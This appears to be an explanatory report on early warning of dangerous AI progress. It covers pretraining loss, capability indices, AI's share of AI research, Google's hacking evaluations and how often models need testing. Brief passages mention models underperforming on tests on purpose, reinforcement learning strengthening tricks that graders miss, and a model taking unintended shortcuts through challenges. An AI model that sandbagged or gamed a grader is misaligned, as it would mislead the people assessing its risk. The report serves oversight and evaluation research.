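In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) says the most likely explanation is a backlog of research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model nicknamed Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, OpenAI's next big advance in pretraining followed five or six months later. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so there was enough time for ordinary human research and a bigger run. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

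The figures fit a backlog well. On METR's trend lines, four years of slow progress and nine months of fast progress add up to a fall in loss of about 0.2. Spread evenly, that would be 0.043 a year, with no break in the trend. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, also gives the idea some support. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A backlog would explain why progress bunched together, but AI could still have helped to clear it.

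The break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this and that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If one tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and another cuts it into 900, and two models predict the whole file equally well, the one with fewer tokens has an 11% higher loss per token, because the same total is divided by a smaller number. This might have hidden some progress in 2024, but it could not produce a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

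More models would help separate these explanations. If OpenAI was clearing a backlog, the steep fall should level off once it has used up the delayed improvements. If AI is speeding up the research, the fall should continue or get steeper. Raschka would also like to see the loss plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

### Limits on loss

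In an interview that The Rupture Brief quotes, Pachocki said, "We must establish a stopping point." He proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Loss is appealing as a limit because a developer can track it during pretraining and stop the run before the model is finished. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

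Lorica's pair, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but index scores of 127 and 149. The Rupture Brief reports, from Kaplan's figures, that o1 also had the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 142.5. The gap in scores is even wider between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI's index puts at about 126 and 152, although their losses differed little. A 2023 government ban on models with a noticeably lower loss than GPT-4's would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in the next three years.

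Kaplan also expects that if a limit stops companies from improving pretraining, they will put more computing power into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning strengthens any trick that the grader misses. Another of Anthropic's objections, as Lorica summarises it, is that companies could spend the pause finding better ways to train, so their models might improve quickly once the limit was lifted.

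The two companies' numbers also aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code, and one codebase may be easier to predict than the other. A limit of 0.75 could therefore be strict for OpenAI and loose for Anthropic.

Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems, and also that no given loss has been linked to a practical test of danger. He also notes that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. It must be above zero because some tokens, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, can't be predicted with certainty. The fall from 0.904 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code removed almost half of the error that better models could remove if the floor is 0.6, but about a fifth if it is 0.2.

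*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), considers a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this would be good but less good than other ways of slowing down, and would include it only alongside other measures. One of their objections is that companies could game the limit, since a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z".

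Such a model would have a much higher loss on ordinary text. Suppose that 1% of tokens contain the letter and that the model gives each of them a probability of one in a billion. Since −ln(10⁻⁹) is about 20.7, those tokens alone would add about 0.2 to the average loss, which is more than a year of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. The model would be almost as useful as before but would appear far below the limit. An inspector with access to the model would spot this trick quickly. A training mix that happened to make the model worse on the test sample would be harder to spot, and the developer might have an innocent reason for it.

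### Putting benchmarks on one scale

A capability index is meant to capture what a finished model can do, including anything it learned from reinforcement learning. Averaging benchmark scores would not work, because the tests differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the approach of Ho, Denain and colleagues, which resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

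expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The slope a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once.

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27% and a model with an ability of 150 should score 73%. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 160, the same two models should score about 5% and 27%. An old model and a new one can therefore be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that models in between share benchmarks with each.

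The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at exactly 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at exactly 150. Every other score has a margin of error. The ranges are about 144 to 149 for o3 and 118 to 131 for the original GPT-4o. The gap between those two models is far too large to be noise, but a gap of two or three points between rival models is often small enough to be.

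A rise from 130 to 140 may not represent the same real improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because researchers keep writing new tests for the skills companies are working on. Old tests become less useful as models improve. On the benchmark with a difficulty of 140, models at 180 and 190 would score 98.2% and 99.3%, and a few faulty questions could hide the difference. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

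### Breaks in the index

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete about half the time. Its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when companies introduced reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

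Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no sign of the speed-up in WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like this. If so, the ECI break was a real speed-up on the kinds of task that companies were training for, but it may be a poor guide to abilities that no company was deliberately training.

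A break in the best score can also hide differences between companies. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), separated the companies and found that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar break until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Because each company sped up once, nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier, and that AI doing research is not the main cause. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's break, so a company's rate of progress can evidently double without their help.

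OpenAI's loss fell sharply in February 2026, but according to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break at that time. If loss and the indices both reflect ability, the fall should have left some trace in them. A research note that METR published on 5 December offers a possible reason why it didn't. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length or check their work. The indices allow many output tokens, so a model can score better by using them well, even if its loss has hardly changed.

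Suppose an index rises by ten points a year. In the first year, two points come from better pretraining and eight from better use of output tokens. In the second year, the shares are reversed. Pretraining loss falls much faster in the second year, but the index rises at the same speed. METR thinks the balance between these two sources has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. This explanation is plausible and would fit the flat loss of 2023 to 2025, but METR presents it as a hypothesis, in a type of publication that gets less review than its research reports.

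### AI's share of AI research

Loss and index scores can show that progress has sped up but not why. The most direct evidence on whether AI is the cause must come from inside AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

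AI's share of the work does not by itself determine how much AI speeds up research. Suppose that AI does 26% of the work instantly, while people do the other 74% at their old pace. The project then takes 74% as long as before, so research goes 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly. But AI also helps people with tasks that it doesn't lead, and it can try ideas that nobody would have had time for, so the real speed-up could be larger than the share suggests. It could also be smaller, if the work that AI led was less useful than the rest.

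Anthropic's public statement about the speed-up from AI may have been accurate, but it was more reassuring than the evidence behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described a significant speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

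### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's researchers were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data, but METR took no payment.

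METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and the answer depends on the choice of data:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
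| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Part of the case for acceleration rests on internal models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show steady progress with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a compromise also fits quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as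 before.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's speed of progress doubled, then on a simple reading it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's contribution. METR's guess partly disagrees with nostalgebraist's explanation, but METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the change in late 2025. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which is a good reason to give its guess more weight.

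Outsiders can't check that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge how long the acceleration could last.

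Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing the best methods for automating AI research could bring on the danger that the assessment was meant to measure. But the public has to rely on the AECI graph, even though METR found other evidence more persuasive. Even METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would let the government see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

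### Acceleration and sudden failure

These measures matter most if failure would be sudden. Officials would then have no smaller harms to learn from, so they would have to rely on tests. But evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of. A general measure may rise before anyone knows which combination of skills is dangerous.

Faster progress also shortens the warning that other indicators provide. Developers set alert thresholds a certain amount of ability below the level they are worried about, and faster progress covers that margin in less time. dprkay puts the recent trend in AECI at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15. With the same test and threshold, a ten-point margin would have given about eight months of warning at the earlier rate and now gives about four.

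The margin would shrink further if the process were self-reinforcing. Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), describes a feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which raises total research effort and so produces more capable models. An "intelligence explosion" would require this loop to be strong enough to keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled although the growth of its training compute did not speed up. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme sceptics, who think extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, and thinks the evidence could go either way.

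He also argues that nostalgebraist's explanation is less reassuring than it sounds. If AI has contributed little to the faster progress, and hiring and experiments didn't speed up either, then each unit of research effort must be producing more improvement than before. That would strengthen the last step of the loop, so AI would have a larger effect once it did take over the research.

General measures are poor predictors of what is about to happen. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's observation that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI could see only afterwards that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Nor does anyone know at what loss, if any, a model could take control of a data centre. A government that sees loss falling quickly has reason to hurry its preparations, but it can't learn from the loss what to prepare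 for.

Loss and index scores add little early warning of gradual failure, because they don't measure how much people depend on AI. AI's share of AI research does record people handing over decisions in one especially important industry, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues want to measure in the wider economy.

### Recognising a break in time

The public learned about the recent breaks late. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, and Pachocki published the data nine months later. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025 and published its assessment in November 2026. Anthropic had released some lower estimates before then, but the delay was still most of a year.

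Insiders could have known sooner. The new trend in OpenAI's loss pulls away from the old one by 0.134 a year. Suppose that individual models typically land within 0.02 of their trend and that an analyst waits for a gap twice that size. The gap takes about four months to open:

0.04 ÷ 0.134 ≈ 0.30 years

That analyst could say that something had changed, but not whether it was a single jump or a lasting acceleration, because both can produce exactly the same result for the next model. To tell them apart, the analyst needs at least one more model, which may take another few months. With a four-month safety margin, the danger could arrive before the analyst can tell which change occurred.

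Acting on less evidence means more false alarms. Suppose a government watches three measures at each of five companies, and each of the 15 series has a 5% chance of showing a false break in any year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. An analyst who can choose the date of the break after seeing the data will find even more false breaks.

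Officials can respond to faster progress before they know its cause. More capable models would arrive sooner than planned whether OpenAI was clearing a backlog, Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, or AI was doing the research. That is enough reason to bring forward tests and security checks. The cause matters more for decisions that would last for years, because a feedback loop may keep speeding up progress long after a backlog would have run out. A government could agree in advance that two consecutive models well above the old trend would trigger an inspection, even if the cause was still disputed.

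It can be hard to tell whether models have crossed a threshold for acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But after eleven weeks inside the company, METR could say only that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out almost four months after the date it covers.

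| Test | Pretraining loss | Capability index | AI's share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Very good inside the company, since it is visible during pretraining | Fair, because the model must be nearly finished | Good for warning of a feedback loop, if companies report it promptly |
| Sensitivity | Poor for gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Good for general ability, poor for untested skills | Fair, because a share doesn't translate directly into speed |
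| False alarms | Backlogs and changes in measurement can look like acceleration | New training methods can cause a break without a feedback loop | AI may lead much work that adds little |
| Resistance to manipulation | Fair with outside access, poor without it | Fair, since outsiders can retest public models but not internal ones | Poor when the company's own models rate the work |
| Ability to act | Good for pausing a run, but no known level marks danger | Good for bringing tests forward | Good for triggering an inspection, poor for deciding when it is safe to continue |

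Outside evaluators could fix some of these weaknesses. An evaluator working inside several companies could test every model on the same secret text and report the loss per character, so that differences between codebases and tokenizers wouldn't distort the comparison. It could also rate a sample of research projects itself instead of relying on the developer's models. Kaplan's post supports placing evaluators inside companies, and METR's assessment is an example of this, but METR worked there with Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic could redact what METR published.

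Companies can pause work on their models when they choose to. According to The Rupture Brief, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at a "real competitive cost". They named no outside body that had checked the pause or could have ordered one.

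## How dangerous-capability evaluations give early warning

Dangerous-capability evaluations start from a particular harm, unlike pretraining loss and capability indices. Testers identify the skills needed to cause that harm and check whether a model has them. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains each step of this process for hacking. Google has since released stronger models but kept the same basic method. The cybersecurity chapter of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers threat models, elicitation, outside testing and an assessment against a critical level.

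### One evaluation from start to finish

Google researchers began with at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. They divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final actions. One or two specialists estimated how much each phase had cost the attackers and how much of the work AI might automate. If AI made an expensive phase much cheaper, more people could afford such attacks.

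The researchers picked out four skills that the attacks required: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. With an outside partner, they wrote 50 challenges that test these skills. In each, the model must capture a "flag" that it can normally reach only by completing the task. Twelve are hard enough for an experienced professional, but each covers only one difficult step of an attack. Google later added 13 challenges that are more realistic and require the model to carry out an entire simulated attack in several stages.

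The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything the model can do. Google's test software prompted the model to plan and revise its plans, and let it run commands, write programs and search the web. The model made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the difficulty, and the challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. In two of the 11, it found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both without the shortcuts, and counted them as solved. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 realistic attacks.

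The experts then compared these scores with a capability threshold, which Google calls a critical capability level. A model reaches the level for hacking if its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm "at severe scale". No formula converts 11 solved puzzles into expected harm, so the experts had to use their judgement. They concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold, an earlier warning level, but not the critical level. Google released the model and kept its safeguards against misuse in place.

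Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it found a large increase in the model's abilities, and gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having the capabilities it associates with making known biological and chemical weapons, but not new ones, so it gave the model the same protections as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8.

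### Lacking an ability and failing to find it

If a model completes a simulated attack once, it can do so under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be incapable or the testers may have given it poor tools or too few attempts. If the model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would reveal the ability only about 10% of the time, but 200 would reveal it about 87% of the time.

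A score of zero out of 13 also doesn't rule out some success at realistic attacks. If the challenges were a random sample of such attacks, the 95% upper bound on the share the model could complete would be about 21%, by the same formula as for a clean incident record. Google's critical level is about help to human attackers, who could do some of the stages themselves. The result is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't reliably carry out whole attacks alone, but weaker evidence about how much it could help a skilled criminal.

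To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testers need to find something that the ability requires and the model can't do. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. If novices can't build a biological weapon without laboratory skills, and a model can't give them those skills, the model doesn't enable them to build one. The argument fails if experts chose the wrong bottleneck, for example because a novice could hire a technician.

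An evaluation also fails to give early warning if attackers are better than the testers at drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers therefore often test a version that rarely refuses requests, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous skill. Even a careful evaluation goes out of date, because users keep finding better prompts and tools after release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for these improvements or giving the result an expiry date.

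Companies need a way to act when the evidence is unclear. Google puts models that it "cannot rule out" being at the critical level in a separate category and treats them as if they had reached it. It initially put Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in this category for biological and other weapons, but further analysis convinced Google that the model was below the critical level.

### Alert thresholds

A company that tested only for the critical level might learn of the danger after a model had passed that level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore sets alert thresholds at lower levels of ability. An alert should go off if a model could reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google then examines how close the model is and prepares a response. If the model is far from the critical level, Google may raise the alert threshold. It may also test more often if models are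 improving too quickly for the safety margin.

The alert for hacking came early. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level in 2025, and so did Gemini 3 Pro that November. ConductAtlas' archive record, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, shows that the next version also reached the alert level but not the critical level. According to Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), which summarizes the model and its tests, the earlier alerts led Google to run extra hacking tests on that model in July 2026. The model was still below the critical level about a year after the first alert.

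That is a long warning, but officials can't tell from an alert that has been on for a year whether the danger is now a month or another year away. They would need a second alert set closer to the critical level. Google could base one on the 13 realistic attacks, particularly if it scored how far the model got in each.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for biological and other weapons, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro didn't, although it did better on a set of biology research questions and about as well on a test of virology troubleshooting. Between the two evaluations, Google had revised its method to give more weight to expected harm in the real world. The new method may well be better, but an official who compared only the alerts would think that Google's models had become less dangerous, when part of the change was in the measurement. Google could avoid this problem by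 scoring one generation of models under both methods.

### Testing an unfinished model

A company can also get earlier warning by testing a model during training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated tests take a few days, while a bottleneck assessment can take a couple of weeks. The company can therefore run the quick tests repeatedly and save the slow ones for models that improve unexpectedly. If the slow tests confirm a danger, it can tighten security before training ends. Unexpectedly low scores also deserve attention, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

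Partial credit helps evaluators see a model's progress before it can complete a whole attack. Suppose an unfinished model completes none of a set of ten-stage attacks, but gets through an average of two stages in March, four in April and seven in May. A score that counted only completed attacks would be zero in all three months.

Results from unfinished models may not apply to the final version. Google ran its full set of biological and chemical tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then did limited testing on the final version to look for changes. The Frontier Model Forum warns that methods for checking such changes aren't yet reliable, so developers should assume the final model may be somewhat more capable than the version they tested.

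### Forecasts from smaller models

Researchers can forecast a model's performance before they train it. They train several small models with the same recipe, measure how results improve with computing power, and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted the score on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to a thousandth of the computing power, but other abilities were harder to predict.

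Researchers were then arguing about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones did much better. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. If dangerous skills emerged in the same way, tests of small models would give no warning of them.

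Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Scoring that counts only exact answers treats a sum with one wrong digit as a complete failure, even if the model got more digits right than its predecessor. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, much of the improvement looked gradual.

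Both observations can be true of a cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. If each step succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others, small improvements in reliability have a large effect on the whole:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
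| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 97.5% | 44% |

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Under the table's assumptions, that success rate implies a reliability of about 96% per step and an average of about 18 steps completed per attempt. The actual average was 22, so the simple model is roughly right, although real steps differ in difficulty and ten attempts is a small sample.

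Measuring the success rate at each step might have given earlier warning of the first successful attack than measuring only completed attacks, which would have shown nothing until shortly before it. The forecast would still have had a wide margin of error, because raising the success rate per step from 95% to 97.5% more than doubles the chance of completing the attack. Tests on small models also can't show the effect of reinforcement learning that the developer hasn't yet designed.

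By 2026, forecasters could project average skill in a field, but they could still be wrong by more than half a year. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, however, describes frontier capabilities as "on trend". A curve that allowed for faster progress might explain the seven-month lead, but a slower trend line can't. Anyone who had planned safeguards around Epoch AI's straight line would have expected a model this capable about seven months later.

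Predicting which model will first do a specific dangerous thing is even harder. The Frontier Model Forum's report on capability assessments describes the science of prediction as "nascent" and says it is difficult to infer a model's final abilities from early versions. Leaving dangerous skills out of training does not prevent surprises either. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for hacking, and attributes any hacking skill it has to general improvement.

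Governments could at least find out how accurate the companies' forecasts are. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies tell governments before a training run how capable they expect the model to be and whether they expect it to approach a risk threshold. Officials could check this against the planned computing power, data and length of training, and later against the test results. Belfield accepts that surprises will happen. But if a company had underestimated its last three models, officials would know to set a lower alert threshold for the fourth.

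### Precursory capabilities

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes tracking the component skills that a model needs before it can do something catastrophic. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems for deception, calls these "but for" skills and would arrange them in zones that lead from basic skills to a red line. A developer would tell a government AI safety institute as soon as it found a new precursor, and the institutes would warn one another. The UK AI Security Institute already measures something similar. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives separate scores for basic precursor skills and for simplified versions of the dangerous tasks, such as an AI copying itself to other computers.

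Apollo's plan works best if models gain the component skills one by one and the dangerous ability follows some time after the last. Gemini 3 Pro is a partial test of this. It had nearly all of the single-step skills in Google's hard challenges but couldn't combine them into a full attack. A chart of precursors would have given a useful early warning that the model was close to the red line, but it would have been a poor guide to when the model would cross it. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time may appear to have every component and still complete a 32-step attack only 3% of the time.

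A more serious problem is that the model may not need a skill that testers consider essential. Gemini 3 Pro took an unintended shortcut in two of the 11 challenges it solved. If officials ruled out an attack because the model lacked a precursor skill, a similar shortcut could prove them wrong. A person, or a second model with the opposite strengths, might also supply the missing skill. Its absence is therefore reassuring only if every plausible route to an attack requires the skill and no person or other model can supply it. The order in which the model gains the other skills matters less.

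If the ability to carry out a full attack appears suddenly because many steps have slowly become reliable, tracking those steps gives warning. But several steps may improve together between tests. If each zone covers three months of normal progress, a model seven months ahead of trend would skip two whole zones on top of the usual advance, and might already be at the red line in the first report on it. More zones wouldn't help unless the company also tested more often.

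### How much can change between tests

If ability doubles every *d* months and a company tests its models every *T* months, ability can grow between tests by a factor of:

2^(T/d)

If a capability measure doubles every four months and tests are six months apart, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 between tests. An alert threshold would have to be below the danger level by at least that factor, or a model could pass both between two tests.

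The calculation needs a unit that can double, such as the task length in METR's time horizon. METR has estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and about four months for more recent models. Even four months may now be too long. If the time horizon sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic's progress did, it would double every two months, although METR based its estimate of Anthropic's speedup mainly on other measures.

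The interval between tests varies too. By the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 4 Argon are about 4.7, 3.1 and 7.8 months apart. Officials also have to wait *r* months for the company to finish its tests and write the report, so ability can grow by a factor of 2^((T + r)/d) between the last clean result and the next report. The table uses an *r* of one month.

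| Months between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 4.1 times |
| 4.7 | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |
| 7.8 | 2.4 times | 4.6 times | 21 times |

Suppose a government decides that hacking becomes too dangerous when a model can do tasks that take a person 20 hours, the length of the UK simulation. With the longest interval, the alert would have to go off at tasks of about 4.4 hours if the doubling time is four months, or 57 minutes if it is two months. Many harmless models can do an hour's work, so false alarms would be frequent.

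These figures assume steady growth. To allow for another model seven months ahead of trend, the government would have to add seven months to the exponent. The factor in the 4.4-hour example would then rise from 4.6 to about 15, and the alert would have to go off at about 1.3 hours.

Testing more often reduces the margin needed. With tests every three months, the same one-month delay and a four-month doubling time, the margin is a factor of two, so the alert threshold could be set at ten hours. A company can decide to test more often, even though it can't speed up its competitors' reports or slow progress across the industry.

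### Reports at release and reports on a schedule

Most full assessments are now tied to a release. Google requires one before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. It may skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if its internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. Later versions need a full assessment only if they are substantially more capable in a way that could undermine Google's case for safety.

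That rule leaves a lot to judgement. Google didn't repeat the full assessment for Gemini 3.6 Flash because it found no material improvement over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the areas its framework covers. Yet one of those areas is AI research, and Google DeepMind reported that the new model scored 63.9% on a test of machine-learning engineering, against 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 49% on long software tasks, against 12%. Both models may still have been far below the critical level for AI research, but a fixed schedule would have required Google to check.

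"Release" can also refer to more than one date. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported on 1 October that Google was giving Argon to selected cybersecurity defenders, but Argon's model card is dated 13 October. The gap matters little when the early users are vetted, but a law that requires a report "at release" should specify which release counts.

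A schedule matters more for models inside the company. The developer in the earlier example starts training on 1 January, begins internal use on 1 June and releases the model on 1 September, so a report at release arrives three months after staff start using the model. If the company tested its most capable model at the end of every quarter, released or not, and reported within a month, officials would have results by the end of July and a month to prepare for misuse by customers.

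Even that would be too late for a model that is dangerous to its own developer. The test at the end of March would come during pretraining, when many benchmarks reveal little, and the next would come a month after internal use had begun. A company could also finish an important round of reinforcement learning the day after a scheduled test. Besides following the schedule, companies should therefore have to test and report before giving staff a much more capable model. In this example, officials would then have the results in May.

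Anthropic already combines both kinds of report. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the company's policy since February 2026 has been to publish a system card for each new model and regular Risk Reports covering all its models. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must also explain how the model changes the last Risk Report.

Regular reports also let a developer revise its judgements when new evidence appears. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about its models' alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend). It then used the revised judgement in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

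Frequent testing costs money and takes experts' time. Nobody could run a large trial with human volunteers on every version of every model, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests running such trials only periodically, to judge the risk from AI models in general. Automated tests are cheap enough to run every few weeks, so a company could run them throughout training, do a bottleneck assessment each quarter and before internal use, and save the human trials for models that set off an alert. It could send the quarterly results with the internal-use summaries that state laws already require.

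## How far evaluation results can be trusted

Testing more often gives earlier warning only if the scores are accurate. If a score is too high, a company wastes time and money on a false alarm. If it is too low, officials may think a dangerous model is safe, just as BP's executives thought a dangerous refinery was safe when its injury rate was low. A score can be too low because testers gave the model too little time or tested the wrong skill, or because the model recognised the test and did badly on purpose.

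### Too little effort

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested how one part of elicitation, the number of tokens a model can use in each attempt, affects results. They ran seven models on attacks against simulated networks, including the 32-step company attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and getting them took money but no technical skill.

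Suppose a government sets an alert at 15 steps, and a model averages ten with the smaller token budget. A 59% gain from the larger budget would take it to almost 16. The score of ten would be accurate for the budget tested, but it wouldn't apply to an attacker who can pay for more tokens. Even the score at 100 million tokens is only a lower limit, because the gains hadn't levelled off.

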